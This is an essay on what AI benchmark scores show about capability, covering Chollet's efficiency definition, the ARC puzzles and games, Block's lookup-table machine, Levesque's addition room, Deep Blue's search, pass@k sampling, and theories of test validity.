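How a skill was acquired can be very valuable evidence of what else its owner can do. The computer scientist François Chollet built a theory of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), starting from chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and can probably learn other things. The inference fails for a program. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the machine nor what its makers learned by building it was much use beyond similar board games.

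Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or with more training data. A programmer who writes out a chatbot's answer to every expected question is building in prior knowledge, and the intelligence at work is the programmer's. As an example of the second method, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one in storage. If the game can produce unlimited data, the program can reach any level of play. But its way of judging similarity never improves, so it gets no better at dealing with anything unlike what it has stored.

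His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. This would have surprised someone who knew only that it had beaten the best players, but perhaps not someone who also knew how long it had trained.

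### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill. For a single task, leaving out some weights, the quantity is

GD / (P + E)

where GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. He measures all three against the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of that program that the learner contains before training. If the program is 1,000 bits long, and someone who had the untrained learner would need only 800 more bits to write it, then P = 0.2.
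- Experience is the useful information that training offers, added up step by step. Information that the learner has already absorbed doesn't count. Information that it failed to absorb counts again the next time it appears, so E can be greater than 1.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing for someone who has both the untrained learner and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. (Chollet's wording at one point suggests the share these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

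Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A learner that stored both training points and used the label of the nearer one would get it right. When the simplest rule from training is good enough for the test, generalisation difficulty is zero.

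The full formula multiplies this fraction by the required skill level and by the value the evaluator places on the task. It adds up the results over every course of training that gets the learner to the required level, weighting each by its probability, so a learner that often falls short loses credit. It then averages over the learner's scope, which is all the tasks it can learn well enough and the evaluator cares about.

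### Two learners with the same skill

Chollet mentions a fast learner that needs ten training steps and a slow one that needs a hundred. Invented numbers for these two learners illustrate the formula. The shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, both learners start with 200 of those bits, and GD is 0.5. Each step contains 80 bits useful to the fast learner, which absorbs them all and so has the missing 800 after ten steps. For the slow learner, each step contains 40 useful bits on average, but it absorbs only 8, so it needs training that contains 4,000 useful bits to gain the same 800. The last row of the table adds a program whose developer wrote in the whole solution.

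| | Steps | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 95% |
| Written by hand | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The fast learner is about four times as efficient as the slow one, and the handwritten program has an efficiency of zero. But all three have the same skill, because Chollet defines skill as the finished program's average score over all possible tests, and the three finished programs could be identical. He calls task performance "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the task is all anyone wants from the system.

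So his argument shows that skill is poor evidence of intelligence unless we know how much prior knowledge and training went into it. It doesn't show that skill gained through large amounts of either is not real skill. A copy of the fast learner made after its training, like Swampman, would start with the whole solution and score zero on his measure for this task, although the two machines would be identical.

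### The ARC puzzles

No general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system. He instead proposed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), intended to hold priors and experience fixed. ARC has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, in the format that ConceptARC later used.

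The puzzles are meant to require only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions people seem to be born with about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A puzzle may involve counting shapes or extending a line until it hits an obstacle, but it never relies on words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean.

Developers also found ways to gain skill at these puzzles through computing power and training data. Early contest entries relied on search. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a newer method, in which a developer uses a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the results, millions of times over. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened with the original puzzles and with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. Its published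 evidence is that output from Google's Gemini 3 included the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that it included millions of imitations.

Models can reach fairly similar scores after very different amounts of training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the original public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's score table, *Results*, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model from Google, at 53.5% and 10.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two models may not have faced the same puzzles. Gemini also had much more training, but not all of it would count against it, since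 Chollet counts only information relevant to the task. Even so, Vakde's model seems to have learned ARC puzzles more efficiently, though Gemini can do many other things.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's newest benchmark, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and a pointer, and gets no instructions, not even the aim of the game. Every game has at least six levels. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

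Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with people playing for the first time, so a player that tries everything scores badly even if it wins. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

Some systems visibly learn as they play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that tries a few moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ones it has ruled out. Like Ryle's mountaineer, it changes what it does because of what it did before. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access and without having trained on the test games.

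The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 97% in about six months. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's 100% also came with such a harness. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting the model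 inside NVIDIA's own agent system. Crediting such a score to the model alone, rather than to the model and its harness together, would repeat the mistake of crediting a chatbot with its programmer's intelligence.

With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

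### Is efficiency the right thing to measure?

Efficiency in learning is a different quantity from ability. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares definitions of artificial general intelligence based on performance, on psychological profiles and on efficiency of learning, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one. A woman who took ten years to learn French may speak it as well as a man who took two. The man would probably learn Portuguese faster, but that doesn't matter when choosing between them for a job as a French interpreter. Chollet could agree, since he distinguishes skill from intelligence.

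ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of the efficiency in Chollet's formula. It counts the actions a model takes in a new game, but not what the model learned in training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Language models trained on much of the internet surely have such priors. New and private games reduce this advantage, but nobody knows by how much. Cost would be another measure of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

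Chollet defends the choice of human priors as the baseline, which can look arbitrary, by arguing that no learner is good at every possible problem. Intelligence therefore always depends on a range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range anyone knows how to assess. He accepts that human minds are not universal either. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

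This is a good reason to test machines on human tasks, but a weaker one to make them start from human assumptions. Chollet admits that his formula doesn't strictly require that, because it already counts each learner's priors against it. He recommends similar priors because measuring them exactly would be impractical. He also wants to hold inborn knowledge constant while treating inborn ways of learning as part of intelligence, though he concedes that the line between them is subjective. The human ability to navigate, for example, could count as knowledge, which would make a person's fast learning less impressive, or as a way of learning, which the test should reward.

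Another worry is that the games measure only a talent for such games. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on them, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score partly to memory, since the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But even a tripled score would be low for games that people can finish in about twenty minutes. Anyone who had used the score to judge how well the model handles new problems would have badly underestimated its ability in mathematics.

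High scores could also overstate a system's general ability. ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Researchers would have to compare scores with success at a range of real tasks to find out how well the scores predict learning elsewhere. In 2019, Chollet put this first among his requirements for a good benchmark and admitted that ARC did not yet meet it.

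## Would a giant lookup table or an exhaustive search have the skill?

System B stores the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers and is small enough for anyone to build. Philosophers have argued for decades about a much larger lookup table that would cover conversation.

### Block's conversation machine

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Passing is weak evidence of intelligence if the judge is gullible. ELIZA, a 1960s program, charmed people by imitating a psychiatrist, although it did little more than spot words like "father" and turn them into questions. A machine might also pass once by luck. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), therefore considers a stricter definition, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone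 says. He then describes a machine that meets this definition but that he thinks has no intelligence.

A large team writes out every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them makes sense throughout. The number of conversations is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and the process repeats until the hour is up.

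The machine has a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, one as White and the other as Black, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Jones seems to be a genius, but the grandmasters are choosing all his moves.

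Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on what happens inside. He denies that this is chauvinism, because Martians could think by a mechanism quite unlike ours, and his argument needs only one kind of process that doesn't count as intelligent. He says the machine's information processing isn't rich enough, but admits that he can't say much more about what richness is.

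His argument depends on the machine being able to hold a sensible conversation for an hour. So he could agree with Harding and Sharadin that someone who has memorised every case has the capability, and still say that the capability isn't intelligence.

Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident rather than programmers had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the thought experiment shouldn't include a team of people acting out the replies. Without a team to credit for the replies, the comparison with a toaster has to rest on the lookup alone, and it seems much less obvious.

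An older objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them are meaningful. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems right for his purpose, but people who read benchmark scores want to know how an actual machine got its answers, and an explanation that requires more storage than the universe can hold is not a serious candidate.

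### A room for adding numbers

Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses an argument about size to challenge the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Searle imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. By following them, he passes for a native speaker to people outside, but he understands no Chinese. Nobody knows what such a book would contain, which makes it hard to say what a person who memorised it would learn, so Levesque replaces Chinese with addition.

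In Levesque's version, the person in the room can't add. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the total. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels. The entry at the last level is always the correct total, a number of up to twelve digits, and the person copies it out. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that the person isn't adding.

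But Book A needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, and most estimates are lower, nearer 10^80. A smaller book wouldn't help. When Levesque wrote, the largest store anyone could build would have held about 10^20 entries, and the chance that it would contain a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10^180.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two digits, and four short procedures. The first looks up a pair of digits in the table. The second uses the table to add a single digit to a three-digit number. The third adds a column of twenty digits by keeping a running total. The fourth works through the columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque says that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't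 realise they are doing it.

Book B also contains a lookup table, so using stored answers can't be what disqualifies Book A. Levesque also imagines Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, all 10^20 of them. The person looks up the sum of the first two numbers, then the sum of that result and the third number, and so on, with some extra instructions for carrying. He counts this as real addition too. It is the method schoolchildren use, except that the "digits" run from 0 to 9,999,999,999.

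Levesque says that the same device would not give someone the ability to add if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers. The person would look up the answer in one step and have no idea how to add a longer list. With Book B or Book C, a page of extra instructions would be enough for lists of any length. He says we are "extending a courtesy" when we say that someone with Book B can add, because we can see how easily the method could be adapted to other sums. His standard is therefore generality, as it was for Millière and Rathkopf, and the size of the task matters because a large task is hard to do without a general method.

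Levesque goes further and claims that once lookup is ruled out, any method that still gives the right totals counts as addition, however odd it looks. He has to exclude phoning a friend and using a calculator, which would work for lists of any size. As an example of an unusual method, he mentions a way of multiplying, published in 1962, that takes far fewer steps than the one children learn and is still multiplication. His claim seems right for sums. It is less safe to assume, as he does, that conversation works the same way, since ELIZA got through short conversations without a giant table and without understanding what people told it.

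### How long a conversation could a table survive?

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and calculates the longest test it could pass in a universe like ours. He first estimates storage very generously, assuming that every region of space of the smallest physically meaningful size could hold one bit. The universe would then hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

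Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table quickly runs out of room. About 670 bits give more than 10^200 possibilities. English carries roughly one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. So 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A table needs entries only for what the judge might say, so if the machine talks half the time, the limit is closer to a minute and a half. Even if the estimate of storage were too small by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would be only 800 words.

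Shieber (2014) later tightened the limit to 27 seconds in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* by allowing for the time signals take to cross such a huge memory. For a machine a mile in radius that stores a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

These limits apply to a machine that can answer everything, but a judge sees only a few conversations. Shieber addresses this with statistics. Suppose a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of 100 random conversations is less than 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations it is less than 1 in 10^27. A judge can therefore infer from a modest sample that a machine has a general capacity, which no lookup table could be large enough to have.

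The inference fails if the judge's questions aren't random or if the machine's makers know them in advance. Shieber's example is a rigged demonstration, which looks just like a fair test to the audience even though the presenter asks only what the program can handle. Shieber shows that a machine that passes a proper Turing test didn't do it by looking up memorised conversations, but he says he hasn't shown that passing is enough for intelligence.

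In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that because the lookup table is finite, some program passes the Turing test, even if no one could ever run it. Anyone who says that computers can't pass must argue that passing would take too much memory or time. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and a sceptic would have to show that every other program that could pass also needs exponentially growing resources.

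Aaronson also describes a popular reply to Searle, which is that a compact program that passed would have a mind although a giant table wouldn't. The reasoning is that nobody can explain how a compact program could converse freely without something like concepts and an ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this very interesting but is reluctant to accept that the difference between exponential and slower growth could decide whether something is conscious. Interpreting scores doesn't require settling that question, because compactness can be evidence of how a program works without being part of what makes it intelligent.

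### Small and predictable tests

The size argument is very strong when a task has an astronomical number of cases and the testers choose among them unpredictably. Pure lookup is then impossible, so a system that keeps succeeding must be computing something.

A published benchmark meets neither condition. It may have 500 questions, and a table of 500 answers fits in a small file. Even if the questions come from a domain with 10^200 members, the table needs only those 500 answers when everyone knows which questions the testers will use. If Levesque's visitors brought the same 100 lists every day, the person in the room could manage with a single sheet of paper.

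Some whole domains are also smaller than they look, and storage capacity keeps growing. Levesque wrote in 2009 that an ordinary computer would struggle to store the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers. There are about 10^12 pairs and each sum takes less than three bytes, so the table would now fit on one hard disk. Chess programs use tables that contain the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults one plays those endings perfectly without any analysis.

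The argument also doesn't exclude systems that mix stored answers with other methods. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well in the test as most people, who are often bored or not listening. A language model that adapts stored answers to similar questions would be a far more sophisticated mixture. It wouldn't need an impossible amount of memory, so the only way to find out how far it can adapt those answers is to ask it new questions.

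### How Deep Blue chose a move

Levesque's person could also guess. The total of the twenty numbers is always below 200 billion, so the person could write down 0, 1, 2 and so on until someone outside says stop. This takes almost no storage, but it takes a great deal of time and relies on someone outside to recognise the right total. Search programs face the same two problems. The best-known search program is IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

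To choose a move, a chess program examines each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores each position at that depth with a formula that its designers wrote to reflect things like material and king safety. Then it works backwards, picking the move with the best score for itself at each of its own turns and the move with the worst score for itself at each of its opponent's turns.

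A chess position has about 40 legal moves. Looking ahead four moves, counting both sides, gives 40^4, or about 2.6 million sequences. Six moves give 4.1 billion and eight give 6.6 trillion. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million a second, the eight-move search would take nine hours. Programs avoid most of this work by skipping replies that can't affect their choice. For example, if a program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and another move lets the opponent win the program's queen for nothing, it can reject that second move without looking at the other replies. Skipping them never changes the result. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, this reduces the eight-move search to about five million positions, which takes a fraction of a second.

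Deep Blue examined vastly more positions than any person could, but it didn't rely purely on brute-force search. Its formula for evaluating positions contained a lot of chess knowledge, and it skipped lines that couldn't matter.

### The argument over Deep Blue

In 1996, when Kasparov lost the first game of an earlier match against Deep Blue but won the match, experts were already arguing about whether Deep Blue was thinking. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reports Herbert Simon's view that a system thinks to the extent that it searches selectively. Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought Deep Blue was selective enough to qualify. Searle answered that he could say the same of his pocket calculator.

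Douglas Hofstadter once classed chess with music and literature as a creative activity. He later said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

Hofstadter's response is the most useful for benchmarks because it separates two claims that a chess result might support: that the machine can play chess, and that it thinks deeply. Deep Blue could obviously play chess. Hofstadter gave up the belief that playing it so well required deep thought. If people valued a test only as a sign of some other quality, and a machine passes without that quality, they have learned that the sign was unreliable. Revising their view of the test is then reasonable, though critics often call it moving the goalposts.

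In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written just after Kasparov's defeat, McDermott (1997) disputes the usual reason for denying that Deep Blue was thinking, which was that it searched "blindly" and didn't understand the positions. He replies that any real explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of smaller steps that aren't intelligent. Neurons, for example, don't understand chess either. He concludes that if we ever build a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

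When people object that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second, McDermott asks how they know, since grandmasters are unaware of most of what their brains do. He does suspect that grandmasters work differently, perhaps by comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied. He says we call it insight when the right comparison just occurs to a grandmaster, but would call it mechanical if a computer went through the 10,000 positions one at a time. He also says chess masters could follow a log of Deep Blue's calculations. IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott compares handing them over to letting him bug a rival's hotel room.

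McDermott nevertheless thinks Deep Blue was at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

His argument refutes the claim that blind steps can't add up to intelligence, but it can't show that Deep Blue's steps did, because each step in Block's machine is equally blind and someone could defend that machine in the same words. The better defence of Deep Blue is that its method was general within chess, so it could find good moves in positions that nobody had ever seen, which no table of stored games could do.

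John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought brute-force search was less general than it seemed. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he imagines chess on a board 8 squares high and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they would divide it into regions and think about each separately. A program like Deep Blue would have so many more moves to consider at each turn that it couldn't look far ahead.

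He blamed the tournaments. Early chess programs had tried to pick out promising moves, as people do, and sometimes threw away good ones. Around 1969 programmers found that they won more games by examining every move, and they stopped working on selection. McCarthy compares this to geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing, which would produce some science but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". (Simon credited Deep Blue with selecting moves, and a footnote in McCarthy's review concedes that it did some of this deep in its search.)

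McCarthy proposed holding tournaments with severe limits on computation. He believed programs could play at champion level with far less of it, and he was right. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it had learned which moves were worth examining.

### Sampling until something works

Language models can also search, and the simplest way is to ask the same question many times. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

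pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, with 100 attempts. With 300 attempts it is 95%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting a benchmark's average into it can be misleading. If a model solves half the problems with probability 0.02 on each attempt and has no chance on the rest, its average is 1%. But 100 attempts per problem will solve only about 43% of the benchmark, and no number of attempts will take it past 50%, because repeated sampling only helps on problems the model has some chance of solving.

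A pass@100 of 63% also means only that the 100 samples probably include a right answer, which someone still has to find. Choosing the most common answer works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time, this method will choose the wrong one, and more samples will make that outcome more certain.

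Even a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers may not reliably identify right ones. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. More attempts won't improve this, because accepted right and wrong answers increase at the same rate.

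Who supplies the checker therefore matters. Some tasks come with one, such as tests for a program or software that verifies every step of a proof. A model that searches with these tools can solve such problems for anyone who has the tools and can pay for the attempts. If the model can check its own work, the checking is part of its skill. But if the evaluator marks 100 attempts against a secret answer key and awards the point when any of them is right, the evaluator has selected the right answer for the model. A user without the key would get 100 answers, of which perhaps one was right.

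The horse Clever Hans worked in much the same way. He counted up from one until his questioner, who knew the answer, cued him to stop. He could "solve" any problem whose answer was a small whole number, but almost none without the questioner acting as a checker.

### Searching for ARC solutions

Chollet's ARC puzzles come with worked examples that serve as a partial check. A solver can write a program to transform the grids, run it on the examples and discard it if it gets any of them wrong. The check is partial because a wrong rule may happen to fit the examples.

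The winner of the first public ARC contest, in 2020, relied on brute-force search. Johan Sonnen Wind, who competed as "icecuber", wrote a large set of simple operations on grids, such as cropping and reflecting, and his program tried combinations of them until it found some that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues later found that nearly half of those puzzles had been solved by at least one entry in the contest, mostly by this kind of search. They considered this a flaw in the benchmark, and when they made ARC-AGI-2 they tried to choose puzzles that would resist such search.

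In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, including attempts to repair the most promising ones. He kept the programs that worked on the puzzle's examples. This method solved 50% of a set of public puzzles, and ARC Prize later measured 43% on puzzles it had kept back.

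GPT-4o's search was more than brute force, even though nearly all of the 8,000 programs were wrong. A Python program of 200 characters is one of about 10^400 strings of that length, and a blind search through them would be as hopeless as Book A, for the same reason. A few thousand guesses were often enough for GPT-4o, which could narrow the possibilities that far only by using something about the puzzle. Wind's program could search less selectively because Wind had already done much of the narrowing himself by choosing a small set of useful operations.

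The best-known result came in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times as much compute. Greenblatt had tested his programs on the worked examples, but o3 produced finished grids, which can't be tested that way. The choice among its 1,024 attempts had to rest on something else, such as how often they agreed.

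ARC Prize estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. At the same rate, the other setting would have cost over $3,400 a puzzle. Later estimates varied because OpenAI never sold that version of the model. The o3 that customers could buy in 2025 was a different version, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, so anyone who had budgeted on the basis of the earlier 87.5% would have expected too much.

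ARC Prize now publishes the cost per task beside each score. In December 2025 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the original kind of puzzle at $11.64 each, which it estimated was about 390 times cheaper than o3's best run a year earlier. In 2026 attention has moved to the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose scoring doesn't count the possibilities a system considers between moves, so the cost is the only sign of how much it searched. The price therefore matters in judging GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run. ARC Prize's contest also does what McCarthy proposed, by restricting entrants to fixed hardware.

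### Should the cost be part of the claim?

One view is that search is a good way to solve problems, and a score should be reported with the computation it took. People search too, as when a chess player tries out lines in her head or a programmer whose tests fail tries something else. A customer who needs working software doesn't mind if the model discarded 99 programs first, provided that the tests are good and the price is acceptable. On this view, "o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle" fairly describes something o3 could do, but the score alone is incomplete.

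Others think a score reached by search can miss what the test was meant to measure, whatever the search cost. ARC was supposed to measure how well a system copes with something new. If a program can solve a puzzle by trying combinations of reflections and crops, its success shows mainly that the puzzle had a short solution. It wouldn't be better evidence of adaptability if the search cost only a few cents. McCarthy made a similar complaint about computer chess, which he compared to breeding fruit flies for racing.

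The first view seems right about what a system can do, as long as its users will also have the checker. The second is right about many things people want to infer, but it applies much more to Wind's program than to Greenblatt's. The number of candidates alone doesn't show this difference, because 8,000 guesses is a lot when there are 10,000 possible answers but very few when there are 10^400.

The dollar cost of running a model falls when chips get cheaper or a company cuts its prices, even if the model searches as much as before. So a 390-fold drop in the cost per puzzle doesn't mean that the newer model needed 390 times fewer guesses. To compare how much the two models searched, a reader would need the number of attempts and the amount of computing, and preferably the score at several budgets. A model that scores 5% on its first attempt and 87% after a thousand depends almost entirely on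 repeated sampling, while one that starts at 85% and reaches the same score hardly depends on it.

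## How do theories of test validity treat the wrong route?

People who set exams dealt with wrong routes long before language models existed, because students guess, cram, copy and sometimes get hold of the questions. They treat this as a problem of validity. Since the 1950s, psychologists and education researchers have developed four influential accounts of what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt the oldest.

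On the imaginary test of quadratic equations, a program that can't do algebra can still score 100% by splitting the middle number into two consecutive parts. All four accounts would reject its score as a measure of algebra, but for different reasons, which call for different checks.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, to deal with attributes that nobody can observe directly. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but there is no similar way to check an anxiety questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining anxiety by its relations to other things, in what they called a nomological (lawlike) network. A theory might predict, for example, that anxious people sweat more when threatened and do worse on complicated tasks. The questionnaire measures anxiety to the extent that its scores match the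 theory's predictions.

Algebra also has a network, since people who can solve quadratics can usually rearrange formulas and solve simultaneous equations. The program that splits the middle number scores 100% on the quadratics and zero on the rest. These results don't fit the network, so a tester should conclude, even without knowing how the program works, that the test isn't measuring algebra in this program.

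### Messick's irrelevant easiness

In 1989, Samuel Messick described two main ways a test can go wrong. It may leave out important parts of the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure, or its scores may differ because of something other than the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. One source of this variance is what he called construct-irrelevant easiness, where clues in the wording give the answer away or the material is familiar to some people, as when a few students have already read the passage in a reading test. Shortcuts and memorised answers both fit this description.

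Messick also wanted evidence about response processes, meaning what test-takers do to reach their answers. Testers can time people or ask them to think aloud. Someone who answers a long problem in two seconds has probably seen it before. Jo and Wilson point out that timing means much less for a language model, because its speed depends largely on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. They suggest measuring how much computation a model allocates to a question instead.

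Messick would say that a feature of the test made it easy for the quadratics program in a way that has nothing to do with algebra. He could not say the same of every memorised answer, because a test of irregular verbs is meant to reward memory. A tester therefore has to define the construct before calling any route wrong.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane's method starts from the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The tester writes out every inference between the marks and that conclusion, lists what each one assumes, and looks for evidence against the weakest. On this account, tests aren't valid or invalid in themselves, only particular interpretations and uses of their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the method to AI and summarise it as

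M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured scores, A is the additional assumptions and I is the conclusion. M can be perfectly accurate while I has no support, because something in A is false. The remedy is often to narrow I. The quadratics program's score does support the conclusion that it can solve quadratics with consecutive whole-number solutions.

The method is easier to follow on a real kind of test. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 problems, mostly bugs, that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a fix, and tests that it can't see decide whether the fix works. Suppose a model passes on 470 of the 500, and its developer uses the result to sell it to companies. The developer's argument runs:

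1. The model fixed 470 of the 500 bugs, or 94%.
2. It would therefore fix about 94% of other bugs from the same source.
3. It is therefore good at fixing bugs.
4. A company can therefore rely on it to fix bugs in its own software.

Inferring the expected score on similar bugs from the observed score is a statistical step. If each failure counts as an error of 1 and each success as 0, the average over the test, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the empirical error, is 30/500 = 0.06. The expected error is the average over an unlimited supply of bugs from the same source. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test bugs are independent of the model, randomly sampled from the source, and numerous enough. With 500 bugs, the margin of error due to chance is about two percentage points either way.

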